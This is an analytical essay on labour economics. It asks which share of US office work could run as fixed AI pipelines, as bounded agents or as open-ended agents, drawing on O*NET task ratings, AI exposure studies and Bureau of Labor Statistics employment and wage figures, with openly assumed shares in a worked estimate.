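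The scores below are invented, for a clerk who enters insurance claims and a loss adjuster who inspects damaged houses.

| Job | Routine | Manual | Abstract | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims clerk | 7 | 1 | 2 | ln 7 − ln 1 − ln 2 = 1.25 |
| Loss adjuster | 4 | 2 | 6 | ln 4 − ln 2 − ln 6 = −1.10 |

The clerk's job comes out as much more routine, as it should. But the index measures routine work relative to the other work in the same job, so a simple job that scores 2 for routine work and 1 for each of the other two kinds gets 0.69, while a demanding job that scores 7 for routine work and 2 and 4 for the others gets −0.13. The index can be used to rank occupations, but it doesn't measure how many hours of routine work a firm has.

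### A shrinking share of jobs

Economists usually estimate the routine share of employment by labeling whole occupations as routine or nonroutine and counting the people in them. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2012) describes a decline in that share over about 35 years and finds that nearly all the job losses in routine occupations came during economic downturns.

*This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers* (Ma, 2025) reports the most recent figures, from an analysis by JPMorgan economist Murat Tasci. Nonroutine cognitive occupations, such as engineers, scientists and lawyers, made up nearly 45% of US employment in 2025, compared with 30% in the early 1980s. The remaining 55% includes nonroutine manual jobs such as food preparation and personal care. These roughly match the service occupations, which employ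 about one worker in six in official counts. Subtracting them leaves just under 40% of workers in routine occupations. The same subtraction gives roughly 56% for the early 1980s, when about one worker in seven had a service job.

These estimates depend heavily on which jobs are labelled routine. Tasci counts sales, office, construction, maintenance, production and transport jobs as routine. That includes truck driving, which Autor and colleagues gave as an example of nonroutine work. Autor and Dorn labelled as routine the third of US employment that scored highest on their index in 1980, so their routine share for that year is 33% by definition, compared with about 56% under Tasci's grouping.

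The share of work that is routine varies between countries, and differences in their mix of occupations explain only part of this. Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2019) surveyed the evidence from individual workers in 47 countries, using measures designed to be consistent with those based on O*NET. Within the same occupation, work differed substantially between countries and was more routine in poorer ones. Differences in technology explained more of this than differences in skills or trade. Applying American task ratings to Indian or Polish employment figures would miss these differences.

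### Occupations, tasks and workers

The share of work that is routine could be much higher or lower than the share of jobs that are routine, even if everyone agreed on which occupations are routine. Suppose 40% of workers are in routine occupations. If they spend 50% of their time on routine tasks and everyone else spends 10%, then 26% of all working time is routine. If they spend 70% and everyone else spends 30%, then 46% of all working time is routine.

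Workers with the same job title also do different things. In *Putting Tasks to the Test*, Autor and Handel asked a representative sample of Americans about their own work and found that tasks vary substantially within occupations as well as between them. These differences also helped predict who earned more within an occupation. O*NET can't capture this variation well. It usually samples 20 to 40 workers per occupation (Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, 2020). That may be enough for a usable average, but the average hides the difference between a claims handler who settles identical windscreen claims all day and one who deals with damaged ships.

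Exposure scores that count every task equally don't reflect how workers divide their time, so Bouquet (2026) weights each task by its share of the work.

The work within an occupation also changes over time. Autor and colleagues estimate that routine cognitive work fell by about 7 points a decade between 1980 and 1998, and that about 2.8 of those points came from changes within occupations. Freeman and colleagues find that most of the change in what American workers did between 2005 and 2015 also came from changes within occupations. The 40% estimate therefore counts people whose job titles economists associate with routine work, some of whom may now do little of it.

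### Judgement inside a fixed sequence

Even a perfect measure of routine work would be a poor guide to which work fits a pipeline, because a pipeline no longer needs rules for what happens inside each step, only for the order of the steps.

In 2003 a program needed explicit rules for each step. Autor and colleagues mentioned neural networks in a footnote, as a technology still under development that had played little part in the computer revolution. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) say that AI is new because it uses data instead of explicit instructions. Reading a handwritten cheque is still nonroutine in the original sense, because nobody has written down the rules for recognising a badly formed 7. But a programmer can now give the image to a model, get a number back and pass it to the next step. The German pet insurance pipeline handles vets' invoices in much the same way.

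Work that requires harder judgements can also follow a fixed sequence of steps. Legal writing is one of the original examples of nonroutine work, but an insurer could answer complaints with a pipeline that sorts each letter by subject, retrieves the policy, drafts a reply and checks the draft against a list of required statements. Drafting the reply takes judgement, but it is always the third step. The system that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment likewise reviews medical necessity at a set step.

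A judgement fits into a pipeline like this if the pipeline can gather everything the model needs before the step begins. Reading one X-ray meets this condition, but diagnosing a patient often doesn't, because the result of one test determines which test to order next. The single entry for "medical diagnosis" in the 2003 table therefore includes some work for a pipeline and some for a bounded agent or a doctor.

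Economists who study AI no longer treat nonroutine work as safe from automation. Liu et al. (2025) expect AI to replace mainly cognitive tasks and so to shift demand towards jobs with lower pay and less education, reversing the pattern of the past two centuries. Tasci warns of large-scale job losses in nonroutine cognitive occupations in the next recession and sees little added risk from AI for routine ones. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) examine how language models and robotics have reduced the technical obstacles that earlier forecasters expected to protect many jobs. If these economists are right, AI will do a great deal of nonroutine work. But this doesn't show that agents will do it, since pipelines can use the same models.

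### Repetitive work with too many exceptions

A high score on O*NET's routine items also doesn't mean that a pipeline could do the whole job. The work can be repetitive, exact and closely supervised, which raises the score, yet involve exceptions that no pipeline covers.

Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 small claims a year. Of these, 9,000 follow one of 20 common paths and take a clerk 3 minutes each. The other 1,000 take 30 minutes each and are spread over 500 rare paths, two claims per path. In one rare path, for example, the policyholder has died, and in another, two insurers cover the same freezer. Writing and testing a branch of the pipeline takes ten hours.

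A branch for a common path handles 450 claims a year and saves 22.5 hours, so in under six months it saves as much time as it took to build. A branch for a rare path saves one hour a year and needs ten years to do the same, by which time the policy terms will probably have changed. If the insurer builds only the common branches, its pipeline handles 90% of the claims, but the other 10% take up 500 of the clerks' 950 hours, or 53%.

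Many of these rare claims count as routine even under the strict 2003 definition, which requires that someone can write rules for them. A patient programmer could write all 500 branches, but it hasn't been worth the time. This may be changing, because AI now writes code cheaply. If a coding agent cut the time needed to write a branch from ten hours to one, each rare branch would save the hour it took to write within a year. Each branch would still be hard to test, because only two real claims a year would use it.

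A language model also handles some exceptions without new branches in the workflow. If invoices arrive in 500 layouts, one model can read them all and the next step stays the same. Exceptions are harder to handle when they change what has to happen next, such as when a policyholder dies and someone has to find out who inherits the claim.

Changing interfaces cause similar problems. A clerk who copies prices from repair firms' websites does the same thing every day, but a script that reads the price from a fixed place on the page fails when a firm redesigns its site. A bounded agent can look for the price elsewhere. The insurer could also require repair firms to submit prices through a standard form, and then a pipeline would be enough. Autor and colleagues credit the economist Herbert Simon with the point that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. They add that cash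 machines took over many of a bank teller's functions without being able to verify a signature. Whether work suits a pipeline therefore depends partly on how much a firm can change the work. A large insurer can impose a form on its suppliers more easily than a small repair shop can impose one on insurers.

The history of automation is another reason to doubt that today's routine jobs are ready for pipelines. Firms have been automating rule-based tasks with ordinary software for half a century, and Autor and colleagues found that routine cognitive work shrank faster within occupations that adopted computers faster. The work left in those jobs may consist largely of exceptions and awkward interfaces that earlier software couldn't handle cheaply. Some of it may remain only because small firms never bought the software, and the occupational data can't distinguish between these explanations.

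### What has to be written down

A firm can judge whether work suits a fixed pipeline by asking whether it can write down in advance the sequence of steps, including the branches, and the standard for a good result. The steps may call for judgement, as long as their order doesn't depend on unexpected findings. The software needs the standard to determine when to repeat a step, send a case to a person or stop.

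| | The firm can write the standard | The firm can't write the standard |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can write the steps | Pipeline with automatic tests, such as paying a vet's invoice | Pipeline with a human check, such as answering a complaint |
| The firm can't write the steps | Bounded agent, such as tracing the heir to a claim | A person, or an agent whose results a person judges, such as negotiating a disputed fire claim |

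These questions separate pipelines from agents, but whether an agent must be open-ended depends on whether the firm can set the task and its end point in advance. An agent told to reduce disputes across the whole business would be hard to supervise, because the firm has no simple way to notice bad results if it can't say beforehand what good ones look like.

An insurer could apply the test to its own records by writing a procedure from last year's claims, then counting how many of this year's claims the procedure covers and how many hours the rest take. It could also ask two experienced handlers to grade the same results separately. If they often disagree, the standard isn't clear enough for software to apply.

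O*NET has no direct question about either condition, and newer ratings made for AI are mostly based on what models can do. The closest O*NET item is the one on structured work, which measures how far workers can decide their own tasks, priorities and goals. But employers may allow that freedom even when the work always follows the same order, or deny it to clerks who have to improvise every day.

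## Task ratings made for language models and agents

Since 2023, researchers have reexamined O\*NET's tasks for language models. Some rate what AI could do. Others look at the tools developers have built, the tasks people bring to a chatbot, or the instructions people write for agents. Those instructions come closer to showing delegation, the handing over of a whole piece of work. None of these measures separates pipelines from agents.

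### Tasks that AI could speed up

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used human raters and GPT-4 to judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each of 19,265 O\*NET tasks without lowering the quality of the work. About 15% of tasks met this standard with the model alone. Including software that someone could build around the model raised the share to 47% in the human ratings and 56% in GPT-4's.

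The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on how many tasks a model alone could speed up (15% and 14%) but disagreed on which ones. Their answers matched for 80.8% of tasks, which implies that GPT-4 picked only about a third of the tasks the humans picked. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the human raters knew more about AI than about most of the occupations.

The question is about time saved, regardless of who or what does the work. A claims handler who uses a chatbot to draft letters twice as fast counts the same as one who has an automated pipeline write them.

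The most widely used version of the score counts a task as 1 if the model alone is enough and 0.5 if it needs extra software. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, show how much exposure scores depend on the 0.5 weight. If a model alone could speed up 20% of an occupation's tasks and extra software would add another 40%, the occupation's exposure is 40% with half credit for the software, 20% with no credit and 60% with full credit.

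Mouchel and colleagues had seven models re-rate O\*NET's tasks, assuming a 2026 chatbot that can plan, browse the web and use office software through the worker's accounts. After they adjusted the ratings to fit records of Claude use, their index showed fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do when tasks that need extra software get half credit, and more than when those tasks get none. They argue that no data can settle how much credit is right. These tasks matter most for the division between pipelines and agents, because whoever builds the software must decide whether to fix its steps in advance.

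### Tasks that AI could learn or take over

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) ask how easily a developer could train AI to do a task by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the task many times and learns to favour whatever scores well. This works best when the developer can simulate the work cheaply and check the results.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, rated 17,951 tasks for the index. It gave zero to tasks that need a physical body, which were 44% of the total, and scored the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how easily someone can verify the result, how much cases vary and how many decisions must be made in sequence. The index converts the average to a 0–100 scale, so an average of 7 becomes 67. Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, and insurance claims and policy clerks score 70.

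Across occupations, the index has a correlation of 0.91 with the 2023 exposure scores. The correlation falls to 0.38 when both measures leave out physical tasks, so much of the agreement is about which work is physical. Power plant operators score high for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the results of their work, but low for exposure because the work involves little text.

The index is a forecast made by a language model, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink haven't tested it against what firms automate. It also can't predict where firms will use agents, because similar cases, few decisions and checkable results make a task easier both to train for and to build a pipeline for.

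*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) directly rates how much of each of O\*NET's 18,796 tasks an agent available in October 2026 could do. Two Claude models made the ratings, setting aside what the law allows and what employers do.

| Level | What the agent could do | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful role | No substantial part of the task | 25.9% |
| Augmentation | Help at each step while a person produces the result | 24.1% |
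| Partial delegation | Finish substantial parts, with a person doing or correcting the rest | 47.6% |
| Full delegation | Finish the whole task, "given only the goal and access" | 2.4% |

The most common obstacle in office work is that a task depends on systems, data or places an agent normally can't reach. A firm could remove some of these obstacles by giving the agent a login. Full delegation is most likely for tasks that, by the models' estimates, take a person about 12 minutes. Longer tasks tend to include at least one step that needs a person.

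These results depend on which model does the rating. One model's ratings imply that agents could take on at least part of the tasks that fill 35% of the world's working time, while the other's imply 51%. Where the models disagreed, on about a third of tasks, the researchers used the lower rating, so the 2.4% is a cautious figure. The ratings also depend on how the prompt is worded. In a pilot, telling the models they were coding agents raised the average rating from 1.33 to 1.64 on a scale from 0 to 3.

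Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño expected occupations to rank differently by delegation (whether an agent could take over a task) than by exposure (whether a model could speed it up). But their delegation scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the 2023 exposure scores, and the highest-ranked occupations were nearly the same.

### What workers want to hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about the computer-based tasks they do, 844 in all, from January to May 2025. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want AI to do a task if it could do it completely. They also rated how much human involvement the task would need, from none (1) through equal partnership (3) to continuous involvement (5). A separate group of 52 AI experts rated what was feasible.

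Workers' average desire for automation was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1% of tasks, but reached 4 or more for only 7%. In 47 of the 104 occupations, equal partnership was the level of human involvement workers chose most often. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks. The project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, reports that the gap was two levels on 16.4% of tasks.

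The ratings of individual tasks are unreliable. After Shao and colleagues adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only 5% of the remaining variation in how much workers wanted automation was between tasks, and the rest was between answers about the same task. With roughly eight ratings per task, about 70% of the variation in the task averages would then be noise, so many tasks could land on either side of the midpoint by chance. The researchers found similar overall patterns in the 238 tasks with the clearest ratings, but they chose those tasks partly because workers agreed about them.

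A worker's wish for human involvement also doesn't show whether they would accept a pipeline or an agent, since both can include human checks.

### Tools that developers have built

In May 2026 the AI company Cohere collected 696,291 tools from seven public directories (Cohere, *Automation's Early Footprint*, 2026). The tools follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. A tool might let a model read a calendar or update a customer's record.

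Cohere matched each tool to the closest O\*NET task and asked a language model whether the tool carried out that task. A tool failed if it only gave a person information or handled one step of a process that a person still coordinated. About 18,000 tools passed, or 2.6%. They covered 1,380 tasks, about 15% of those that software could do. Of the 923 occupations, 419 had no tools.

Occupations with higher exposure scores tended to have more tools, with a correlation of 0.54 across 178 occupations. In 65 occupations that the Stanford survey also covered, the number of tools rose with the experts' ratings of feasibility but was unrelated to what workers wanted.

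Cohere's data show what developers have published, but not whether anyone uses it. They also leave out tools that firms build for their own systems, and those tools may do much of the back-office work that O\*NET describes. Cohere therefore regards 2.6% as a minimum.

Either a pipeline or an agent can call a tool, so the 2.6% doesn't measure agents' share of work. If a single tool completes a whole task, its programmers have probably fixed most of the steps in code, and the model only has to decide when to use it. An agent has more to decide when it must combine smaller tools. Cohere sorted the tools that didn't match into 1,136 categories of work and found that 693 of the categories were pieces of familiar tasks. The directories don't show whether a pipeline, an agent or a person puts those pieces in order.

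### What people use Claude for

Massenkoff and McCrory's measure for Anthropic, called observed exposure, covers tasks that AI could speed up and that people already bring to Claude at work. A task counts if the 2023 ratings class it as feasible and it appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. It gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if a person works on it with Claude. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

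Claude covered 33% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while 94% were feasible in theory. Coverage was 75% for computer programmers and 67% for data entry keyers. About 30% of workers were in occupations with no coverage.

According to Mouchel and colleagues, a task passes the threshold at 100 observations, or about 0.0025% of traffic, which implies around four million observations in all. A task that Claude did 100 times therefore gets the same credit as one it did 100,000 times, if both have the same mix of automatic and shared use, so the 75% doesn't mean that Claude does three quarters of programming.

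The measure also misses a lot. A task rated not feasible in 2023 doesn't count, however much people use AI for it. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched scored above zero. A zero may mean that nobody uses AI for the task, or that people use a different AI product for it, as lawyers do with specialist software.

Automatic use includes calls from firms' own software, where Anthropic increasingly sees customer service work. These calls could come from a pipeline that sorts complaints or from an agent that resolves them, and logs of agent products are better evidence for telling the two apart.

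### Instructions that people write for agents

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, look for a stronger sign of delegation than a conversation with a chatbot. They study skills, which are text files that give an agent instructions for a particular kind of work. Each file begins with a short description of what the skill does and when to use it. Many programmers publish their skills on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

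The researchers started with 3.8 million skill files from July 2026. They removed files they couldn't retrieve, descriptions that were too short or not in English, skills unrelated to work, and duplicates. They compared the remaining 887,568 with 17,951 O\*NET tasks.

A language model converted each skill description and each task into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. The closer two lists are, the higher their similarity score. A task's score is its average similarity to all the skills:

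task score = (sum of its similarities to every skill) / 887,568

The Agentic Adoption Index averages these scores for each occupation, giving more weight to more important tasks. It ranges from 0.041 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons to 0.191 for computer programmers. Management analysts are also near the top, at 0.185.

An average over all skills can't show that existing skills cover an occupation's tasks well, although Lee and colleagues interpret a high score that way. If 1,000 skills fit a claims task closely, with a similarity of 0.9, and the rest have little to do with it, at 0.05, the task scores 0.051. Another task could score 0.12 if no skill fits it but its wording is vaguely similar to all of them. The index may therefore favour jobs whose descriptions are worded like the typical skill. Counting only close matches would be a better test of coverage.

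The results differ from forecasts made before language models. Lee and colleagues compared the index with Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimates of which occupations computers could take over. Those estimates rated technical writers and tyre builders as high risk, and management analysts and oral surgeons as low risk. Of the four, only technical writers and management analysts score high on the new index. The older forecast rated routine work as at risk, while the skills mostly match work with information.

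The researchers compared the occupations in the upper half of their index with those at high risk in the older forecast. Of the occupations in either group, 33% were in both. Two unrelated halves of the same list would also overlap by a third, so the index looks unrelated to the older forecast, not opposed to it.

The index has a correlation of 0.56 with an earlier version of the reinforcement-learning scores and 0.47 with the 2023 exposure scores, but only 0.26 with Anthropic's observed exposure. Lee and colleagues suggest that people write skills only where AI can do the work reliably, because writing one takes more effort than trying a chatbot. They may be right, but about half of occupations score zero or close to it on Anthropic's measure, which makes a strong correlation harder to find.

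### Why the best-paid professions score lower

Among occupations that need a bachelor's degree, doubling the wage raises the index by about 0.025, after adjusting for exposure. Among those that need a master's degree or more, doubling the wage lowers it by about 0.013.

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Highly paid professionals may rely on judgement and personal contact that they can't specify in advance. Or they may be able to specify their work but choose not to, because they have the independence to control how fast others turn it into a procedure. One year of data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the gap narrows as agents improve, professionals probably couldn't specify the work before. If it persists, it becomes more likely that they are choosing not to.

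The mix of occupations may also matter. Oral surgeons, podiatrists, prosthodontists, dermatologists and general dentists are among the 20 lowest scorers, and much of their work is physical. The adjustment for exposure should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. The people who publish skills on GitHub are also mostly technical early adopters, so a surgeon's low score may partly reflect who writes the files.

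### Is a written procedure a sign of agency?

A skill file can be evidence against agency. If an insurer's skill lists, in order, the steps for settling a storm claim, it is a fixed pipeline written in English instead of code, although the model may follow it less strictly than software would. If the explanation based on judgement is right, people also write few skills for work they can't specify in advance, so the index would be low in the jobs that most need an agent to choose its own steps.

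But many agents have several skills and decide which to use. An agent handling a disputed claim might use one skill to read a repair estimate, find that the dates don't match, and then use another to write to the builder. People wrote both procedures, but the agent chose their order. Some skills may also give general advice, such as how to write to a bereaved customer, without listing steps.

That makes it a bounded agent, because its task is still set. A skill file alone can't show whether an agent is open-ended.

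The index doesn't distinguish these cases, because Lee and colleagues compared only the skills' descriptions, not their instructions, with O\*NET. Reading a sample of the instructions would show how many set a fixed order. Records of agents at work would still be needed to show whether agents follow that order, and whether anyone runs the skills at all.

### Can someone fix the steps in advance?

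No measure directly rates whether a person could write down the order of a task's steps, including the branches, before a case arrives. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) proposes a measure of whether an agent's abilities cover an occupation's whole workflow. Its example is a paralegal, who must decide which clause to research first and when to involve a partner. The measure would show whether an agent could coordinate the work, but not whether a pipeline could do it just as well.

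Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, scores tasks by whether people produce a first version of something or judge whether it is correct. These scores help show where human checks matter, but they don't describe the order of the steps. The Stanford survey comes closer by letting workers say that a task needs human involvement because it is dynamic and they have to adapt to changing circumstances. However, workers saw that option only if they had already said the task needed at least moderate collaboration, so the survey misses changeable tasks that they would happily hand over.

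The nearest existing measure is the rating of how many decisions a task requires in sequence, one of the eight features in the reinforcement-learning index. A single-step task gets 10, and one with dozens of interdependent decisions gets 1. Tasks that don't need a body average 5.4, and the middle half score between 4 and 7. The rating for how much cases vary, which averages 4.4, is less useful here because a model can often handle that variety within a single step.

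The number of decisions is still an imperfect guide, because it doesn't determine how predictable they are. The eight features also tend to rise and fall together, with one factor accounting for 69% of their variation, so the model may partly be rating how difficult a task seems overall.

Better ratings of O\*NET tasks would help separate pipelines from bounded agents, but they would show less about open-ended agents. Most entries describe a particular piece of work, not a broad goal that an agent could break into its own subgoals. Managers' work probably comes closest to such a goal. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that agents could do at least part of the tasks that make up 82% of managers' work, but could complete very few of those tasks without a person.

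## A worked estimate from task data

This rough estimate of how much work needs each form of AI combines official figures on jobs and pay with assumptions about how each kind of job divides. In American jobs done mainly on computers, 4% to 13% of hours need open-ended agency, meaning that whoever does the work has to choose the subgoals as well as the steps. A fixed pipeline would fit 28% to 53% of hours, and the rest needs a bounded agent. Weighting by wages instead of hours raises the open-ended range to between 5% and 17%.

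These percentages describe what the work requires as firms organise jobs today, not what firms will buy. The job counts and wages are official figures, but the shares are judgements because no survey measures how the hours in a job divide between the three classes. Readers who disagree with a share can change it and redo the calculation.

### Which jobs to count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts US employment at 155.5 million jobs in May 2025 and gives the average pay in each occupation. It leaves out the self-employed, including freelance designers and independent consultants, who may do more open-ended work than employees.

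The estimate covers nine occupational groups with 57.9 million jobs, which account for 37% of American jobs but half of all wages. It leaves out mainly physical groups, such as food preparation, transport and construction, which make up about 44% of jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). It also leaves out cashiers and other retail sales workers (5%), as well as teaching, healthcare and social service professionals (14%), who do a fair amount of desk work but spend most of their time with people.

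The Bureau counts jobs, not hours, so the estimate assumes that every job takes the same number of hours.

### What ratings of discretion can show

Two O\*NET ratings, both on a scale from 1 to 5, seem well suited to this purpose. O\*NET OnLine's *Accountants and Auditors* describes one as workers' freedom to determine their tasks, priorities and goals, and the other as their freedom to make decisions without supervision.

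A high score on the first rating means a job is less structured, though the rating is easy to misread. It used to be called "Structured versus Unstructured Work", and Virginia Career VIEW's *Customer Service Representatives*, a page on a careers website, still uses that name. The page gives customer service representatives 67.4 out of 100 and describes the item as the extent to which a job is structured for the worker, which makes their jobs appear fairly structured. Singulariki's *Customer Service Representatives*, on a website that compiles O\*NET data, gives them 3.4 out of 5 for freedom to determine their tasks. The two figures match once the 5-point rating is multiplied by 20, so the score out of 100 also measures freedom.

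Neither rating converts into a share of hours. O\*NET describes customer service representatives as giving basic or scripted answers to routine inquiries, and they score 4.5 for repeating the same tasks, compared with an average of 3.26 in Singulariki's *Importance of Repeating Same Tasks*. Yet if their 3.4 for unstructured work were converted into a share, with 1 meaning none of their work and 5 meaning all of it, 60% of their work would be unstructured.

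The rating for freedom to make decisions has a similar problem. Singulariki's *Freedom to Make Decisions* gives an average of 4.09 across 894 occupations. Chief executives score 4.95, about the same as motorboat operators (4.96) and carpet installers (4.87). A carpet installer works without a supervisor present, but the customer has already chosen the carpet and where it goes. The ratings help somewhat in ranking office jobs, but they don't show how much of a job involves choosing goals.

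In 2025, 48.1% of workers in arts and media had a self-paced workload, compared with 18.5% of all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18.5 percent of workers had a self-paced workload in 2025* (2026). The figures come from the Bureau's Occupational Requirements Survey, which asks employers what their jobs demand. They measure who controls the amount and timing of work. An illustrator who decides when to draw may still have to draw exactly what the client ordered.

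The survey's question about review is more relevant, because an open-ended agent works for long stretches without approval. In 2023, supervisors reviewed the work of 33.3% of workers more than once a day, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024). But that figure covers all workers, including those in kitchens and factories.

For particular office jobs, the survey offers only indirect signs of discretion. In 2024, 52.0% of accountants had a supervisor present, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and auditors*. The survey also measures whether workers can pause for a short break, though this has little to do with whether they can choose their goals. The Bureau's *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2026) reports that more than 95% of software developers and 91.9% of lawyers could take such a break,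 compared with 53.5% of all workers.

### The inputs

Groups that seem similar share the same ranges because the evidence is thin and the ratings can't support finer distinctions.

| Group | Jobs, millions (sourced) | Mean annual pay (sourced) | Sign of discretion (sourced) | Pipeline (assumed) | Open-ended agent (assumed) | Bounded agent (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 11.13 | $145,260 | Chief executives score 4.95 for freedom | 10–30% | 10–30% | 40–80% |
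| Science | 1.47 | $94,600 | None | 10–30% | 10–30% | 40–80% |
| Arts and media | 2.05 | $79,790 | 48.1% have a self-paced workload | 10–30% | 10–30% | 40–80% |
| Computing and mathematics | 5.26 | $120,080 | Over 95% of software developers can pause work | 15–40% | 5–15% | 45–80% |
| Architecture and engineering | 2.62 | $106,830 | None | 15–40% | 5–15% | 45–80% |
| Business and finance | 10.54 | $95,230 | Supervisor present for 52.0% of accountants | 25–50% | 2–10% | 40–73% |
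| Legal | 1.31 | $139,510 | 91.9% of lawyers can pause work | 25–50% | 2–10% | 40–73% |
| Sales, without retail sales workers | 5.74 | $79,880 (calculated from sourced figures) | Real estate brokers score 4.89 for freedom | 25–50% | 2–10% | 40–73% |
| Office and administrative support | 17.75 | $51,560 | Customer service representatives score 3.05 for freedom | 50–80% | 0–2% | 18–50% |
| Hours per job | Equal in every group (assumed) | | | | | |

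Office work gets the highest pipeline share because much of it is data entry, billing and answering standard questions. The range starts as low as 50% because exceptions take so much time. In the earlier example of an insurer's small claims, rare cases were 10% of the claims but took 53% of the clerks' hours.

In business, law and sales, a client or employer usually sets the aim, such as closing a sale or checking a contract, so little of the work is open-ended. Software developers and engineers more often help decide what to build next.

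Managers get a higher open-ended share, but not a majority. Chief executives are only 2% of the group, and food service managers outnumber them. A manager who decides what a department should pursue also approves expenses, fills shifts and prepares budgets.

The share for bounded agents is what remains after subtracting the other two classes, so it is lowest when both of those are at the top of their ranges.

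### The arithmetic for two groups

There are 11,132,700 management jobs. If 10% to 30% of the hours are open-ended, that is equivalent to 1.11 to 3.34 million jobs. The range for pipelines is the same. For bounded agents it is 40% to 80%, or 4.45 to 8.91 million jobs.

Weighting the estimate by wages means multiplying the number of jobs by the average pay of $145,260, which gives a wage bill of $1,617 billion. Open-ended work and pipeline work each account for $162 billion to $485 billion of it, and bounded work accounts for $647 billion to $1,294 billion.

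Office and administrative support has 17,753,430 jobs and a wage bill of $915 billion. Pipelines would fit 50% to 80% of the hours, equivalent to 8.88 to 14.20 million jobs and $458 billion to $732 billion in wages. Bounded work makes up 18% to 50% of the hours, or 3.20 to 8.88 million jobs and $165 billion to $458 billion in wages. Open-ended work makes up at most 2% of the hours, or 0.36 million jobs and $18 billion in wages.

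Adding up all nine groups in the same way gives 2.21 to 7.69 million jobs' worth of open-ended work, or 3.8% to 13.3% of the 57.87 million jobs. The wage shares are percentages of the nine groups' total wage bill of $5,391 billion.

| Class | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 28–53% | 22–46% |
| Bounded agent | 34–69% | 37–73% |
| Open-ended agent | 4–13% | 5–17% |

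Weighting by wages shifts the result towards agents because managers hold 19% of these jobs but earn 30% of the pay, while office workers hold 31% and earn 17%.

With every assumed share at the middle of its range, pipelines account for 40% of hours, bounded agents 51% and open-ended agents 9%. The ranges for pipelines and bounded agents overlap, so either class could be larger. Open-ended work is the smallest class throughout because of the shares assumed. If all of managers' work were open-ended and the other groups stayed at the middle of their ranges, open-ended work would still be the smallest class by hours, at 24%, but by wages it would be larger than pipeline work, at 35% compared with 28%.

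### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the middle of each range and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Open-ended share of hours | Open-ended share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 10.8% |
| Management at 10% or 30% | 6.6% or 10.5% | 7.8% or 13.8% |
| Business, legal and sales at 2% or 10% | 7.3% or 9.8% | 9.6% or 12.0% |
| Computing and engineering at 5% or 15% | 7.9% or 9.2% | 10.0% or 11.7% |
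| Science and arts at 10% or 30% | 7.9% or 9.2% | 10.3% or 11.4% |
| Office work at 0% or 2% | 8.2% or 8.9% | 10.6% or 11.0% |
| Managers work 20% more hours for the same pay | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Include a quarter of teaching, healthcare and social service work, at 6% open-ended | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Count all management, science and arts work as open-ended | 28.8% | 39.3% |

Of the assumed shares, the one for management affects the estimate most, so better evidence on how managers spend their time would improve the estimate more than better evidence on any other group.

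The pipeline share depends more on office work. Moving that group from 50% to 80% raises the pipeline share of all hours from 35.5% to 44.7%. Business, law and sales matter more when the share is measured by wages. Moving them from 25% to 50% raises that share from 30.4% to 38.1%.

The last row of the table has a much larger effect than changing any single percentage. It classifies whole jobs instead of the steps inside them, so a job counts as entirely open-ended if the person doing it chooses some of the goals.

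### An audit, step by step

Suppose a company asks an internal auditor to find waste and fraud and lets the auditor decide where to look. The job as a whole is open-ended because the auditor has to turn a broad goal into specific investigations. But O\*NET's task list for accountants and auditors includes many narrower tasks. The table below adapts some of them to a 40-hour audit, with invented hours.

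| Step | Hours | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to investigate | 4 | Open-ended agency |
| Check the account books against accepted procedures | 10 | Pipeline |
| Compare inventory records with the ledger | 6 | Pipeline |
| Trace the causes of discrepancies | 10 | Bounded agent |
| Write up the findings in a standard report | 6 | Pipeline |
| Recommend changes to management | 4 | Bounded agent |

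Counted by steps, 22 of the 40 hours (55%) fit a pipeline, 14 (35%) need a bounded agent and 4 (10%) are open-ended. The open-ended share is at the top of the range assumed for business and finance, where many accountants spend their time preparing tax returns or reconciling accounts and rarely decide what to investigate.

This breakdown works only if the steps stay separate. Suppose that while tracing a discrepancy, the auditor finds payments to a supplier nobody had thought to check, and must decide whether to drop the inventory check and investigate the payments. Tracing discrepancies then includes choosing new goals. If all ten hours of tracing count as open-ended, the open-ended share rises to 14 of 40 hours, or 35%. The same audit can therefore be counted as 10%, 35% or 100% open-ended, depending on how often the findings change its aims and whether one counts steps or whole jobs.

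Splitting the job also makes it harder to decide what to investigate next, because that decision depends on what the earlier checks found, including oddities too small to go in a report. An auditor who did all the checks remembers them, but a manager who receives six separate outputs may not see the connection. Ngo raised this difficulty about passing an overall impression from one AI service to another.

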